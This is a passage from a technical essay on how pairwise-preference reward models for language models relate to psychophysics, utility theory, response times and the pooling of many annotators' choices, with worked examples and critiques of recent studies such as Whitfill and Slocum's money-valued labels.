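Case III also assumes that the noise in one item is unrelated to the noise in another, and researchers can't tell from pairwise choices alone whether it is. An annotator in a generous mood might think better of both responses, which increases the spread of each impression but cancels when the annotator compares them. If the same people judge every pair, researchers can also use which choices tend to go together. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, show how to fit Thurstonian models to such data. Some ambiguity remains even then, and Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, examines which patterns of spreads and correlations are still equivalent.

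We can tell a curved scale from uneven noise if we can measure the values independently of the comparisons, as we can for weights and sounds. If we had such a measure for the responses, we could check whether the noise grows with their value.

### Weber, Ekman and Stevens

In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ernst Weber had people compare weights. According to the textbook figures in Macmillan's *7.2 Psychophysics*, a typical person could just distinguish 15 grams from 15.5 and 90 grams from 93, a difference of one part in thirty in both cases. For the lengths of lines, the difference was one part in a hundred. Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives Weber's law an exact form, in which people tell two stimuli apart in a fixed proportion of attempts if the ratio between the stimuli is fixed.

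Weights under Weber's law behave like the four responses in the table. If we fitted scores to people's judgments of which of two weights is heavier, the scores would follow the logarithm of the weight in grams. Anyone trying to learn the weights from the scores alone would have only a concave transform of the weights.

Weber's law, however, does not describe how heavy the weights feel. Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus. Sensations then have roughly constant noise, and differences noticed equally often also feel equally large. Gösta Ekman instead proposed that the noise in a sensation grows in proportion to the sensation, which is now called Ekman's law. Both proposals are compatible with the same judgments of which weight is heavier. Thurstone pointed out more generally that one of Weber's and Fechner's laws can hold without the other when spreads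 are unequal, because Weber's law concerns how often people confuse two stimuli and Fechner's law concerns how far apart the stimuli seem.

Support for Ekman's law came from magnitude estimation, a method that the psychologist S. S. Stevens championed. Participants give each stimulus a number in proportion to how strong it seems, so a tone that sounds twice as loud gets twice the number. Stevens found that the numbers are roughly proportional to a power of the physical intensity, I^n, where n depends on the sense. Ekman's law then follows from Weber's. If people just notice an increase of a fraction w in the stimulus, that increase multiplies the sensation by (1 + w)^n at every level. *Frequency of occurrence as a psychophysical continuum* (Rubin, 1976) reports that when Robert Teghtsoonian made this calculation for a range of senses in 1971, the just noticeable rise in sensation was always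 close to 3%. The calculation uses the exponents from magnitude estimation, so it isn't independent evidence that the method measures sensation correctly.

Stevens extended the argument to attitudes, which have no physical scale, in *A metric for the social consensus*, a 1966 review in *Science*. He argued that scales built from how often people confuse two items are close to the logarithm of direct magnitude estimates. We should find this relation if magnitude estimates measure the values correctly and the noise grows in proportion to those values.

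Rubin's own experiment is closer to text. Twelve students compared words that occur 100 times per million words of English with words of six other frequencies, from 1 to 199 per million, and judged which was more common. Rubin converted the choice percentages to normal deviates, which a probit model uses as score differences. These deviates correlated at 0.98 with the logarithm of the frequency and at 0.80 with the frequency itself, so a score fitted to these choices would be a concave transform of a countable quantity. But the result depends heavily on the rarest words. If we recompute the correlations from Rubin's percentages without the words that occur once per million, they are 0.84 for the logarithm and 0.89 for the raw frequency. An earlier experiment that Rubin reanalysed gives better support. In it, 50 people judged words whose frequencies ranged from about 1 to 75,000, and the correlations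 were 0.97 for the logarithm and 0.65 for the raw frequency.

The 3% figure did not hold for words. Rubin combined the students' choices with an exponent from magnitude estimates of word frequency and found that a just noticeable rise in judged frequency was 181%. The spread may still grow in proportion to magnitude for judgments like these, but its size has to be estimated from the judgments themselves.

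### Doubts about direct estimates

The case for multiplicative noise in sensations depends on how well magnitude estimation measures them. Christopher Poulton argued that the exponents largely reflect the range of stimuli in an experiment. If participants use a similar range of numbers whatever they judge, a wide range of stimuli produces a small exponent. According to Rubin, both sides of this debate came to agree that the range matters, but disagreed about whether that makes the exponent an artifact. Rubin's data count against range as a complete explanation. By the formula that fits the senses, an exponent of 0.70 should have come from words whose frequencies differed by a factor of 150, but the words in that study differed by a factor of 300,000. In *Sensation-growth equations for non-zero threshold sensation*, Nizami objects more broadly that no credible direct measure of the magnitude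 of sensation exists.

Ordinary rating scales also produce different results from magnitude estimation. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, had 144 people choose between all 190 pairs of 20 abstract paintings and rate each painting from −10 to 10, both before and after the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fitted the pooled choices well. The average ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of worth, which accounted for 89% of the variation in the earlier ratings and 97% in the later ones. When 196 people judged 20 faces, the figures were 93% and 98%, with a choice model that also included the gender of the face.

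Kattner and Gast treat worth as the real scale of liking and the ratings as a compressed report of it. On their reading, people liked the top painting more than 16 times as much as the bottom one. The same data are also consistent with the opposite reading, that the ratings are right and the Bradley–Terry scores, which agree with them, don't need to be exponentiated. The ratio of 16 also depends on using one particular power of worth. The square root of worth would fit the choices equally well and give a ratio of 4.

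The published spreads of the ratings don't settle the matter either. The standard deviation across participants was 4.6 points for the least liked painting and 4.0 for the most liked, so the spread didn't grow with the rating. But the spread would be constant even if the noise in liking grew in proportion to liking, as long as people reported the logarithm of their liking. Eisler also notes that variation between people, which these figures measure, can follow a different pattern from variation in one person's judgments.

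### What carries over to written answers

Thurstone thought equal noise was a safe assumption for lifted weights, where experimenters make the cylinders look alike and even keep them at the same temperature. He thought it unlikely for English compositions, which differ in how ambiguous their quality is. Responses from a language model differ in the same way. An annotator has little reason to hesitate over a short, correct answer to an arithmetic question, but might find an ambitious poem brilliant one day and overwrought the next.

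That is a reason to expect unequal spreads, but not to expect them to grow with quality. There is some evidence that spreads grow in judgments of pleasure. Hedrih (2023), in *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, reports on experiments in which people judged pleasantness less accurately as it increased. Whether the same holds for the helpfulness or accuracy of an answer is an open question, and the spreads could easily shrink as quality rises.

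Suppose that four summaries of an article contain 8, 4, 2 and 1 factual errors, and that annotators judge error counts as people judge weights, by their ratio. Each summary then beats the one with twice as many errors two times in three, so the scores are again 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. If what we care about is the number of errors removed, the values are 0, 4, 6 and 7. The score now rises faster and faster with value, which makes it a convex transform. Applying the concave function

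g(r) = 8·(1 − exp(−r))

to the scores gives exactly 0, 4, 6 and 7. Here a concave transform adds no diminishing returns at all. It only converts the score back into a count of errors removed. Weber's law held in this example as strictly as it did for weights, but the magnitude that annotators judged was a defect.

Error counts are one of the few properties of a text that we can measure independently of annotators' judgments. We have no such measure for most of what annotators respond to, such as tone, insight or tact. Judgments of text also combine several qualities, and a single scale can easily fail. In Kattner and Gast's experiment with faces, the plain Bradley–Terry model fitted women's and men's choices separately but failed on the pooled choices.

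### Reward models that learn a spread

Some recent models do allow unequal noise. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) divides each score difference by a spread that depends on the pair, then applies the logistic link. It ranks whole chatbots, using data from a public website where people had cast more than two million votes on over 150 models. Even with so many votes per chatbot, the individual spreads and correlations have no unique solution, and Ameli and colleagues interpret only quantities that are the same in every solution, such as a measure of how dissimilar two chatbots are.

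*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces each response's score with a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. So the network can give a response a wide distribution, or one with two peaks if annotators disagree about it.

This flexibility makes the choices less informative about the scale, because the formula uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose A always gets a 2, and B gets a 1 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%. A wins 60% of the time, although B has the higher mean rating, 2.6 against 2. Now relabel the five ratings as 1, 2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3. A still wins 60% of the time, but it now has the higher mean, 2 against 1.8. The order of the means reverses because the relabelling changes the ratings before we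 average them.

The designers add information from outside the comparisons. They have some responses labelled good, normal or bad, and train the network to concentrate each response's distribution in the matching part of the scale. These labels help fix the level of a response, which comparisons leave open. They don't determine how much better a good response is than a normal one, since that depends on the numbers the designers assigned to the ratings. The reported accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4% aren't evidence for the spacing between ratings either, because they measure how well the model picks the better response.

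The fitted variance is also not necessarily the noise of Case III. The designers interpret it partly as the network's confidence, and a network can be uncertain about an unfamiliar kind of text even when annotators would all agree about it. Repeated labels could distinguish the network's uncertainty from disagreement among annotators. If a response is ambiguous to annotators, and they choose it over a clear response half the time, the ambiguous response should lose to poor responses more often than the clear one does. It should also beat excellent responses more often.

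## Do score differences show how strongly a person prefers?

A response may win nearly every comparison because it is far better than its rival, or because it has a small advantage that is easy to see. The labels are the same in both cases. To read a score difference as strength of preference, we have to assume that people choose more reliably when they prefer more strongly, and that this relation is the same for every kind of difference. A concave transform makes returns diminish in units of score, so using one to express diminishing returns to quality requires an assumption like this.

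### Equally noticeable, equally large

The assumption that equally noticeable differences are equal is more than a century old. Fechner applied it to sensation, and in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth applied it to the smallest perceptible increments of pleasure. A reward model uses win rates instead of a threshold of perception, so two pairs of responses with the same win rate get the same score difference.

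The random-utility model gives a reason to read score differences as strength of preference. If the model's fixed values represent how good an annotator thinks each response is, and the noise has the same distribution in every comparison, then the win rate depends only on how strongly the annotator prefers one response to the other. This fits common experience, since people tend to hesitate between things they like about equally.

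Most twentieth-century economists refused to talk about the strength of preferences. Baccelli and Mongin divide their view, ordinalism, into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices only reveal the ranking. The economist R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that no act of choice could express the intensity of a preference, so the only evidence for it was introspection or asking people. The philosopher Patrick Suppes accepted the first claim and rejected the other two. He held that people compare differences in preference as well as options, and that their choices can reveal those comparisons.

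Suppes looked for such evidence in choices between gambles, in exchanges of goods, and in choices that vary when a person repeats them. For varying choices, the rule is that the difference between w and x is at least as large as the difference between y and z if

P(w beats x) ≥ P(y beats z).

This is the relation in Debreu's theorem. Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether Suppes thought this rule was about preference, though he switched freely between the language of choice and the language of preference differences.

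### The pony and the bicycles

Savage put his example of the boy, the pony and the two bicycles to the psychologist Duncan Luce in a letter. If choice probabilities showed differences in value, the boy's two slight leanings and his one unhesitating choice would mean that

u(pony) − u(ordinary) = a small positive number,
u(better) − u(pony) = a small positive number,
u(better) − u(ordinary) = a large positive number.

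But the third difference is the sum of the first two. If the boy chooses each slightly preferred option 52% of the time, the first two differences are each 0.08 in Bradley–Terry scores, and the difference between the two bicycles should be 0.16. If he takes the better bicycle 99% of the time, that rate implies a difference of 4.6, almost 29 times as large. Luce and Suppes discussed the example at length in 1965 and admitted that they could not fully accommodate it.

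The boy may think the better bicycle is only somewhat better, but he can see the improvement at once because the bicycles are otherwise the same. Comparing either bicycle with a pony is harder because he has to weigh different kinds of advantages.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, turn this observation into a theory. In their model, two options with a given difference in value are easier to compare if they share more features, and also if one comes close to being at least as good as the other in every respect. The complexity measures they derive from these two postulates predicted errors, inconsistent choices and people's own uncertainty in experimental data.

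A model of this kind can fit the boy's choices. Suppose the ordinary bicycle, the pony and the better bicycle have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the noise depends on the pair, as in the general model with a spread s(a, b). The model reproduces the percentages if the spread is 12.5 for any comparison with the pony and 0.44 for the two bicycles. Alternatively, every option could have equally large normal noise, with the noise in the two bicycles moving together because a sudden enthusiasm for cycling raises both. The correlation between them would have to be 0.998.

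So the example shows that we can't read differences in the boy's values from his choice percentages without knowing how easy each comparison is, though he may still have values with meaningful differences. The same problem arises with reward models, because two drafts that differ in one corrected sentence are much easier to compare than two essays with different arguments. A Bradley–Terry model represents that extra ease as a larger difference in value.

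*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example closer to annotators' work. One pair of responses differs only in an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Annotators would choose the corrected version nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two corrections as equally important.

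That conclusion requires the two percentages to be equal, and "nearly 100%" covers a wide range of scores. Suppose one response contains both errors. Annotators prefer the text with the spelling corrected to the uncorrected text 99% of the time, and when they can correct only one error, they choose the medical one 99% of the time. Correcting the spelling then raises the score by 4.6 points and correcting the medical error raises it by 9.2, so the medical correction alone would beat the uncorrected text 99.99% of the time. Comparing the two corrections directly can therefore distinguish improvements that look alike when annotators compare each with the uncorrected text.

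Even so, a ratio of two to one poorly describes the gap between a misspelling and a danger to health. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical improvement has a value of 100 and each minor improvement a value of 0.2. If a minor improvement were worth 4.6 score points, the medical one would have to be worth about 2,300 to keep the same ratio. No direct comparison could reveal a lead that large, because annotators occasionally press the wrong button.

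### Frequencies and preferences

Baccelli and Mongin argue that when a theorem derives a utility function from axioms, the numbers represent only what the axioms are about. Debreu's axioms compare frequencies of choice and contain nothing about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. His theorem therefore gives no reason to call u(a) − u(b) a strength of preference, even if everyone's choices fit a difference model perfectly.

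They make the same argument about gambles. Suppose a person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y. According to expected utility theory,

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y), which rearranges to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The second inequality shows only that the person chose one gamble over another, though it looks like a comparison of strengths. Their attitude to risk could explain that choice, and the axioms of expected utility are about choices under risk.

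Baccelli and Mongin add that theorists developed models of varying choices for people who have no stable ranking of the options, or who have one but make mistakes in acting on it. They find it very strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences.

The first argument shows that we need a further premise linking choice frequency to preference strength, but not that this premise is false. The definition of a column of mercury doesn't mention heat, but the column's length is good evidence of temperature, and people could learn this by comparing different kinds of thermometer. The second argument is less persuasive for annotators, who can be sure how much better an accurate answer is than an inaccurate one and still miss the inaccuracy when they are in a hurry. To test the premise, we need another measure of preference strength to compare with the scores.

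### Exchanges and payments

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, described one way to measure utility differences. A housewife who has a toaster and a waxer may choose between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she presumably gains at least as much utility as she would have by trading the waxer. With enough appliances and trades, we could rank all the utility differences, and under Suppes and Winet's axioms this ranking determines a utility scale except for its zero and unit.

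Baccelli and Mongin think exchanges are the only kind of choice in Suppes's work that is really about preference differences. The method is easy to apply to language models. An annotator would see two prompts, each with a poor answer, and could replace only one answer with a better one. Someone who always approves of both the spelling correction and the medical correction could still show which matters more by choosing between them.

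The housewife is also choosing between two pairs, because she ends up with a waffle iron and a waxer instead of a toaster and a blender. Suppes and Winet therefore have to assume that owning one appliance doesn't change the value of another. Answers would have to be independent in the same way, and they might not be if the two prompts came from one conversation. Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had used the method.

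Suppes and Winet's other proposal is to compare differences in utility by how much a person will pay. If a person will pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u, the difference in utility between x and y is at least as large as the difference between u and v. They assume only that people pay more for larger differences, not that a five-dollar payment indicates a difference five times as large as a one-dollar payment.

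### Money values for 25,000 pairs

Whitfill and Slocum put the money proposal into practice, with the stronger assumption that payments are proportional to differences in value. They begin with a theorem. Suppose two language models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better response to one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their labels are identical, so a training method that uses only those labels cannot give both developers the model they want.

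The theorem assumes noiseless labels that give only the order of two responses, so it doesn't rule out learning from choice probabilities. However, real datasets seldom contain the repeated labels needed to estimate those probabilities. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. Ordinary training therefore makes trade-offs between prompts even though nobody has specified which prompts matter.

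To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, who judged over 25,000 pairs of responses from two public collections of conversations. For each pair, a labeler chose the better response and stated the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the worse one. In some versions of the task, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. One labeler gave 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, while a slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family received 0.13. The labelers estimated that the task took 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons.

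No one paid for a response, so Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier findings that stated and real payments usually don't differ much. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data, and labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

In the first comparison with the Bradley–Terry model, the distribution of money values was more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. Whitfill and Slocum count this as evidence against the model. But the model assumes that the noise in each comparison is logistic. It doesn't specify how score differences vary from pair to pair, which depends on the pairs in the dataset. If every pair had a score difference of exactly 1, the distribution of differences would be a single spike, but the model could still be correct, with the higher-scored option winning 73% of the time.

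In the second comparison, Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model by DPO and another by CDPO, a cardinal version that fits differences between implied scores to the money values by minimizing squared error. On held-out pairs, the squared error of the CDPO differences was 55.92% smaller than that of the DPO differences. They infer that the money values contain information about preference strength that ordinary training misses.

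CDPO had an advantage in this test because its training objective was also the measure of success. Suppose the DPO differences correlate at 0.5 with the money values, both average zero, and the DPO differences are 1.5 times as spread out. Dividing the DPO differences by three would then reduce the squared error by 57% without adding any information. Whitfill and Slocum matched the spread of the money values to that of Bradley–Terry models before training. But even with equal spreads and the same correlation, halving the DPO differences would reduce the error by 25%, because smaller predictions tend to have lower squared error when labels are noisy. A fairer test would rescale the DPO differences first, or compare only how well each model predicts the order of the money values.

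The downstream experiments, particularly the first, provide better evidence. Labelers compared two language models that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each model as a whole. They also gave a plain choice and a money value for each prompt. Training adjusted a single number, the share of each model in a mixture. With the loss functions that Whitfill and Slocum used, DPO then favours the model that wins more prompts, and CDPO favours the model with the larger total money value.

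Across 401 cases, CDPO's choice of model matched the labeler's overall preference in 90.27% and DPO's in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO's choice matched in 91.67% and DPO's in 33.33%. These add up to more than 100% because a tie in the labeler's overall judgment counts as a match for both methods. The money values clearly helped to predict overall preferences. Labelers gave their overall preference as a separate judgment, but they had just stated three amounts and may have added them up. The experiment does not compare money values with Bradley–Terry scores based on repeated choices, because DPO had only one label for each prompt.

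In the second experiment, a reward model supplied the "true" values. CDPO learned from the differences between these values and DPO only from their signs. CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The improvement came mainly from pairs with large differences. So the sizes of differences are useful when they are known and success is measured by the same values, but the experiment doesn't show whether money or choice frequency is the better measure of how strongly people prefer something. The signs were also free of noise, so no pair had the inconsistent choices that a Bradley–Terry model treats as evidence of a small difference.

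The third experiment used the labelers' real judgments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by money value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

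The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the importance weights and sorted the improvements into substance and style, so those rows don't depend on the money values. CDPO did better on substance and worse on style, as we would expect if the labelers put higher money values on substance. The differences in importance and substance are only about three points, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose by only 2.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 55%.

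The results also depended on how strongly training penalized drift from the original language model. With a weaker penalty, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a stronger penalty, both favoured it 34% of the time, although CDPO still did better on the weighted measures. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by less than half a point.

If payments are proportional to differences in value, they should also add up. The amount a labeler would pay to go from D to B, plus the amount to go from B to A, should equal the amount to go from D to A. Checking this requires three responses to the same prompt, but Whitfill and Slocum collected only pairs.

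### Health states and years of life

Health economists have for many years compared choice-based scores with another measure of how strongly people prefer one health state to another. In a choice experiment, people choose between descriptions of ill health, and a logit model turns the choices into scores. In a time trade-off, people say how much time in full health would be as good as a longer time in a given state. Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods for Converting DCE Values*, note that choice experiments are arguably easier for people but don't produce values on the scale that economic evaluation requires, where full health is 1 and death is 0. Researchers therefore use time trade-offs to convert the scores to that scale.

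Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, publish both kinds of number for ten states of children's health. Each state has one of three levels in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. They analysed the choices of 1,001 adults, who each judged 15 pairs, and time trade-offs by 203 adults in a separate sample. All of them had to imagine the health of a ten-year-old. If score differences are proportional to strength as the time trade-off measures it, the last column of this table, calculated from the published figures, should be constant:

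| Health state | Loss of score | Loss of time trade-off value | Loss of value per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some low mood only | 0.70 | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Some pain only | 0.91 | 0.098 | 0.108 |
| Some trouble moving only | 0.61 | 0.093 | 0.152 |
| Extreme low mood, some problems elsewhere | 4.97 | 0.508 | 0.102 |
| Extreme trouble moving, pain and low mood | 7.79 | 0.765 | 0.098 |
| Extreme problems in all five areas | 11.38 | 1.232 | 0.108 |

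A loss above 1 means that people judged the state worse than death. The ratios vary little except for mild trouble moving, and for the four states not in the table they lie between 0.097 and 0.110. Wong and colleagues converted all the scores with a single factor of about 0.105, which reproduced the ten time trade-off values with an average error of 0.027. A conversion based on the worst state alone had an error of 0.047.

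The result is also evidence against a strongly curved relation. If the loss of value were proportional to the square root of the loss of score, and we matched the two at the worst state, some low mood on its own would reduce value by 0.31. The participants put the reduction at 0.08.

This is the best support here for reading score differences as strength of preference, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The two states in every pair had the same level in exactly two of the five areas, and the researchers printed the areas that differed in bold. That kept the comparisons fairly similar in difficulty, so problems like the pony and the bicycles were less likely to arise. The figures are also averages over people, so they can't show whether any one person's choices match that person's trade-offs.

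Answers to time trade-off questions also depend on how people feel about death and about years far in the future. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, surveyed 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago to find out which way of anchoring choice experiments agrees best with time trade-offs. In some methods, people compare ill health with immediate death, and in others they compare lives of different lengths. The choice of anchor changes the factor that converts points of score into value, but it doesn't change the ratios between score differences, because the same factor multiplies them all.

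### How long people take to choose

Response times can indicate how strongly a person prefers an option without any extra questions. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person deciding between A and B keeps a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero and drifts towards A at an average rate d, with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the tally reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model with d equal to the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B).

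With these boundaries, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model also predicts how long the choice takes. Write P for the probability of choosing A and T for the average time. The tally ends at ½ with probability P and at −½ otherwise, so its average end point is P − ½. The random fluctuations average out, so the end point must also equal the drift multiplied by the time:

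d·T = P − ½, and therefore d = (P − ½)/T.

Response times remain informative when choices no longer are. If the drift doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, the probability of choosing A rises only from 99% to 99.99%, but the average response time falls by almost half. Response times can also show differences in caution. For the same drift, an annotator who waits for twice as much evidence before deciding takes longer and has Bradley–Terry scores twice as large.

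Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times to relax assumptions about noise. Without such assumptions, choice percentages don't even reveal which option a person values more. Suppose that A seems better by 1 unit in 60% of judgments and B seems better by 3 units in the other 40%. A wins more often, but B is better by 0.6 units on average. If people decide faster when the difference seems larger, they will choose B faster than A. Under this assumption, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that people value A more if, within every time limit, they choose A at least as often as B. Standard random-utility and drift-diffusion models produce data that satisfy this condition for the better option. If the noise is also the same for every pair, researchers can use response times to predict choice probabilities for new pairs.

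Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to reward learning. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model can't adapt to every new kind of annotator from examples with only preference labels, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if the drift-diffusion model holds. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also uses a diffusion model, with a loss function designed so that small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards. *ResponseRank* assumes much less. It uses response times only to rank comparisons by strength of preference, and only within a group, such as one annotator's comparisons, because slow and fast readers' times aren't comparable.

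None of these methods can by itself distinguish a fast choice that reflects a strong preference from one that reflects an easy comparison. Ranking within one annotator's work removes differences in reading speed between people, but an annotator will still notice some kinds of error sooner than others. Suppose an annotator sees a misspelling in two seconds, needs two minutes to find a dangerous dose in another answer, and is almost certain to choose correctly both times. The drift-diffusion formula would then give a preference for correct spelling sixty times as strong as the preference for the safe dose.

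## What does a score mean when many people's choices are pooled?

Developers usually fit one reward model to the choices of many people, which gives each response a pooled score. A response can lose some comparisons because the same person might choose differently if asked again, or because people want different things. The Bradley–Terry model treats both the inconsistency and the disagreement as noise around a single set of values.

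Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, so the fitted score gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. This could happen because everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 70% of the time, or because 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. In the second case, the gap is only the log odds of a vote, and it stays the same whether getting A would deprive the 30% of a little convenience or something they badly need.

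*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

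A second label from the same person can distinguish the two populations, because two independent answers from one person would agree 58% of the time in the first population and always in the second. Labels from two different people agree 58% of the time in both, so they can't separate inconsistency from disagreement. The 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers has the same limitation because it compares different people. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) notes this limitation in a set of posts that three annotators each labelled for hate speech, where a 2–1 split could mean that one annotator misread the post.

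### Disagreement shrinks the differences

We can calculate the effect of disagreement exactly if everything is normally distributed. Let d be the value of A minus the value of B for one person, and suppose that d varies across people with mean m and standard deviation τ. Each person's comparison also has normal noise with standard deviation s. A randomly chosen person picks A if d plus the noise is above zero. That sum has mean m and variance s² + τ², so

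P(A beats B) = Φ(m / √(s² + τ²)).

For a person with average values, the probability would be Φ(m/s). Pooling therefore multiplies the probit score difference by 1/√(1 + τ²/s²). With m and s both equal to 1, the results are:

| Spread of opinion (τ) | Pooled difference | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 62% |

The logistic link has no such simple formula, but pooling shrinks the lead in a similar way. If people's Bradley–Terry leads average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled lead is 0.61.

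If the spread of opinion were the same for every pair, it would only change the unit of the score. But people might agree that a date should be correct and disagree widely about whether a joke belongs in the answer. Correcting the date could then raise the score three times as much as adding the joke, even if the two changes are equally valuable on average.

Under these normal assumptions, the majority at least favours the response with the higher average value. When disagreement is lopsided, as in the Pell Grant example, the majority can favour the response with the lower average.

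### Borda count

With three or more responses, pooling can reverse the order even when every majority agrees with the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each response by its average win rate against the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF.

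The proof is short. Suppose that annotators compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each response any score. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which requires

Σ F(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y beats z), summed over all other responses z,

where F is the logistic link. So the model matches each response's average win rate, even if it gets the individual percentages wrong. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same field, so the scores and the Borda counts must have the same order.

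Suppose a user asks how to speed up a slow laptop. Answer A gives a command to type, B explains which settings to change, and C is B with needless padding. Each person's choices are perfectly consistent, and 60% of people are comfortable typing commands.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Average win rate | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: command | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% | 1.24 |
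| B: settings | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C: settings, padded | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 20% | 0 |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the comparisons, A would score 0.41 higher than B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so scores can depend on how many variants of each answer the developers sampled.

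Under this rule, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would rank first.

These percentages don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A's odds are 1.5 against both B and C, so B and C should have equal worth, but B always beats C. A developer with enough labels could notice this mismatch. With only two responses, any percentage fits the model, so there would be no mismatch to notice.

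Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. This replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majorities they win. A would then come first, but a 60% majority and a unanimous one would produce the same label.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model whose score differences are β times the differences in utility. β is the same for everyone, and a larger β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons,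 in the population where this ratio is largest, so a method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average.

They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible responses. If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

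A population like the one in their proof shows where the loss comes from. With β at 4.6, suppose 19% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 81% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choice probability only 49 points from an even split, while the majority's preference moves theirs by 11. Weighted by group size, the two effects cancel, so every comparison comes out at 50%. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the data.

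If the minority shrinks to 15%, the special response wins only 48% of its comparisons, although its average utility is still higher, at 0.15 against 0.085. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, describe the general problem: single votes measure the average win probability, and because the link is curved, the option with the higher average win probability can have the lower average utility.

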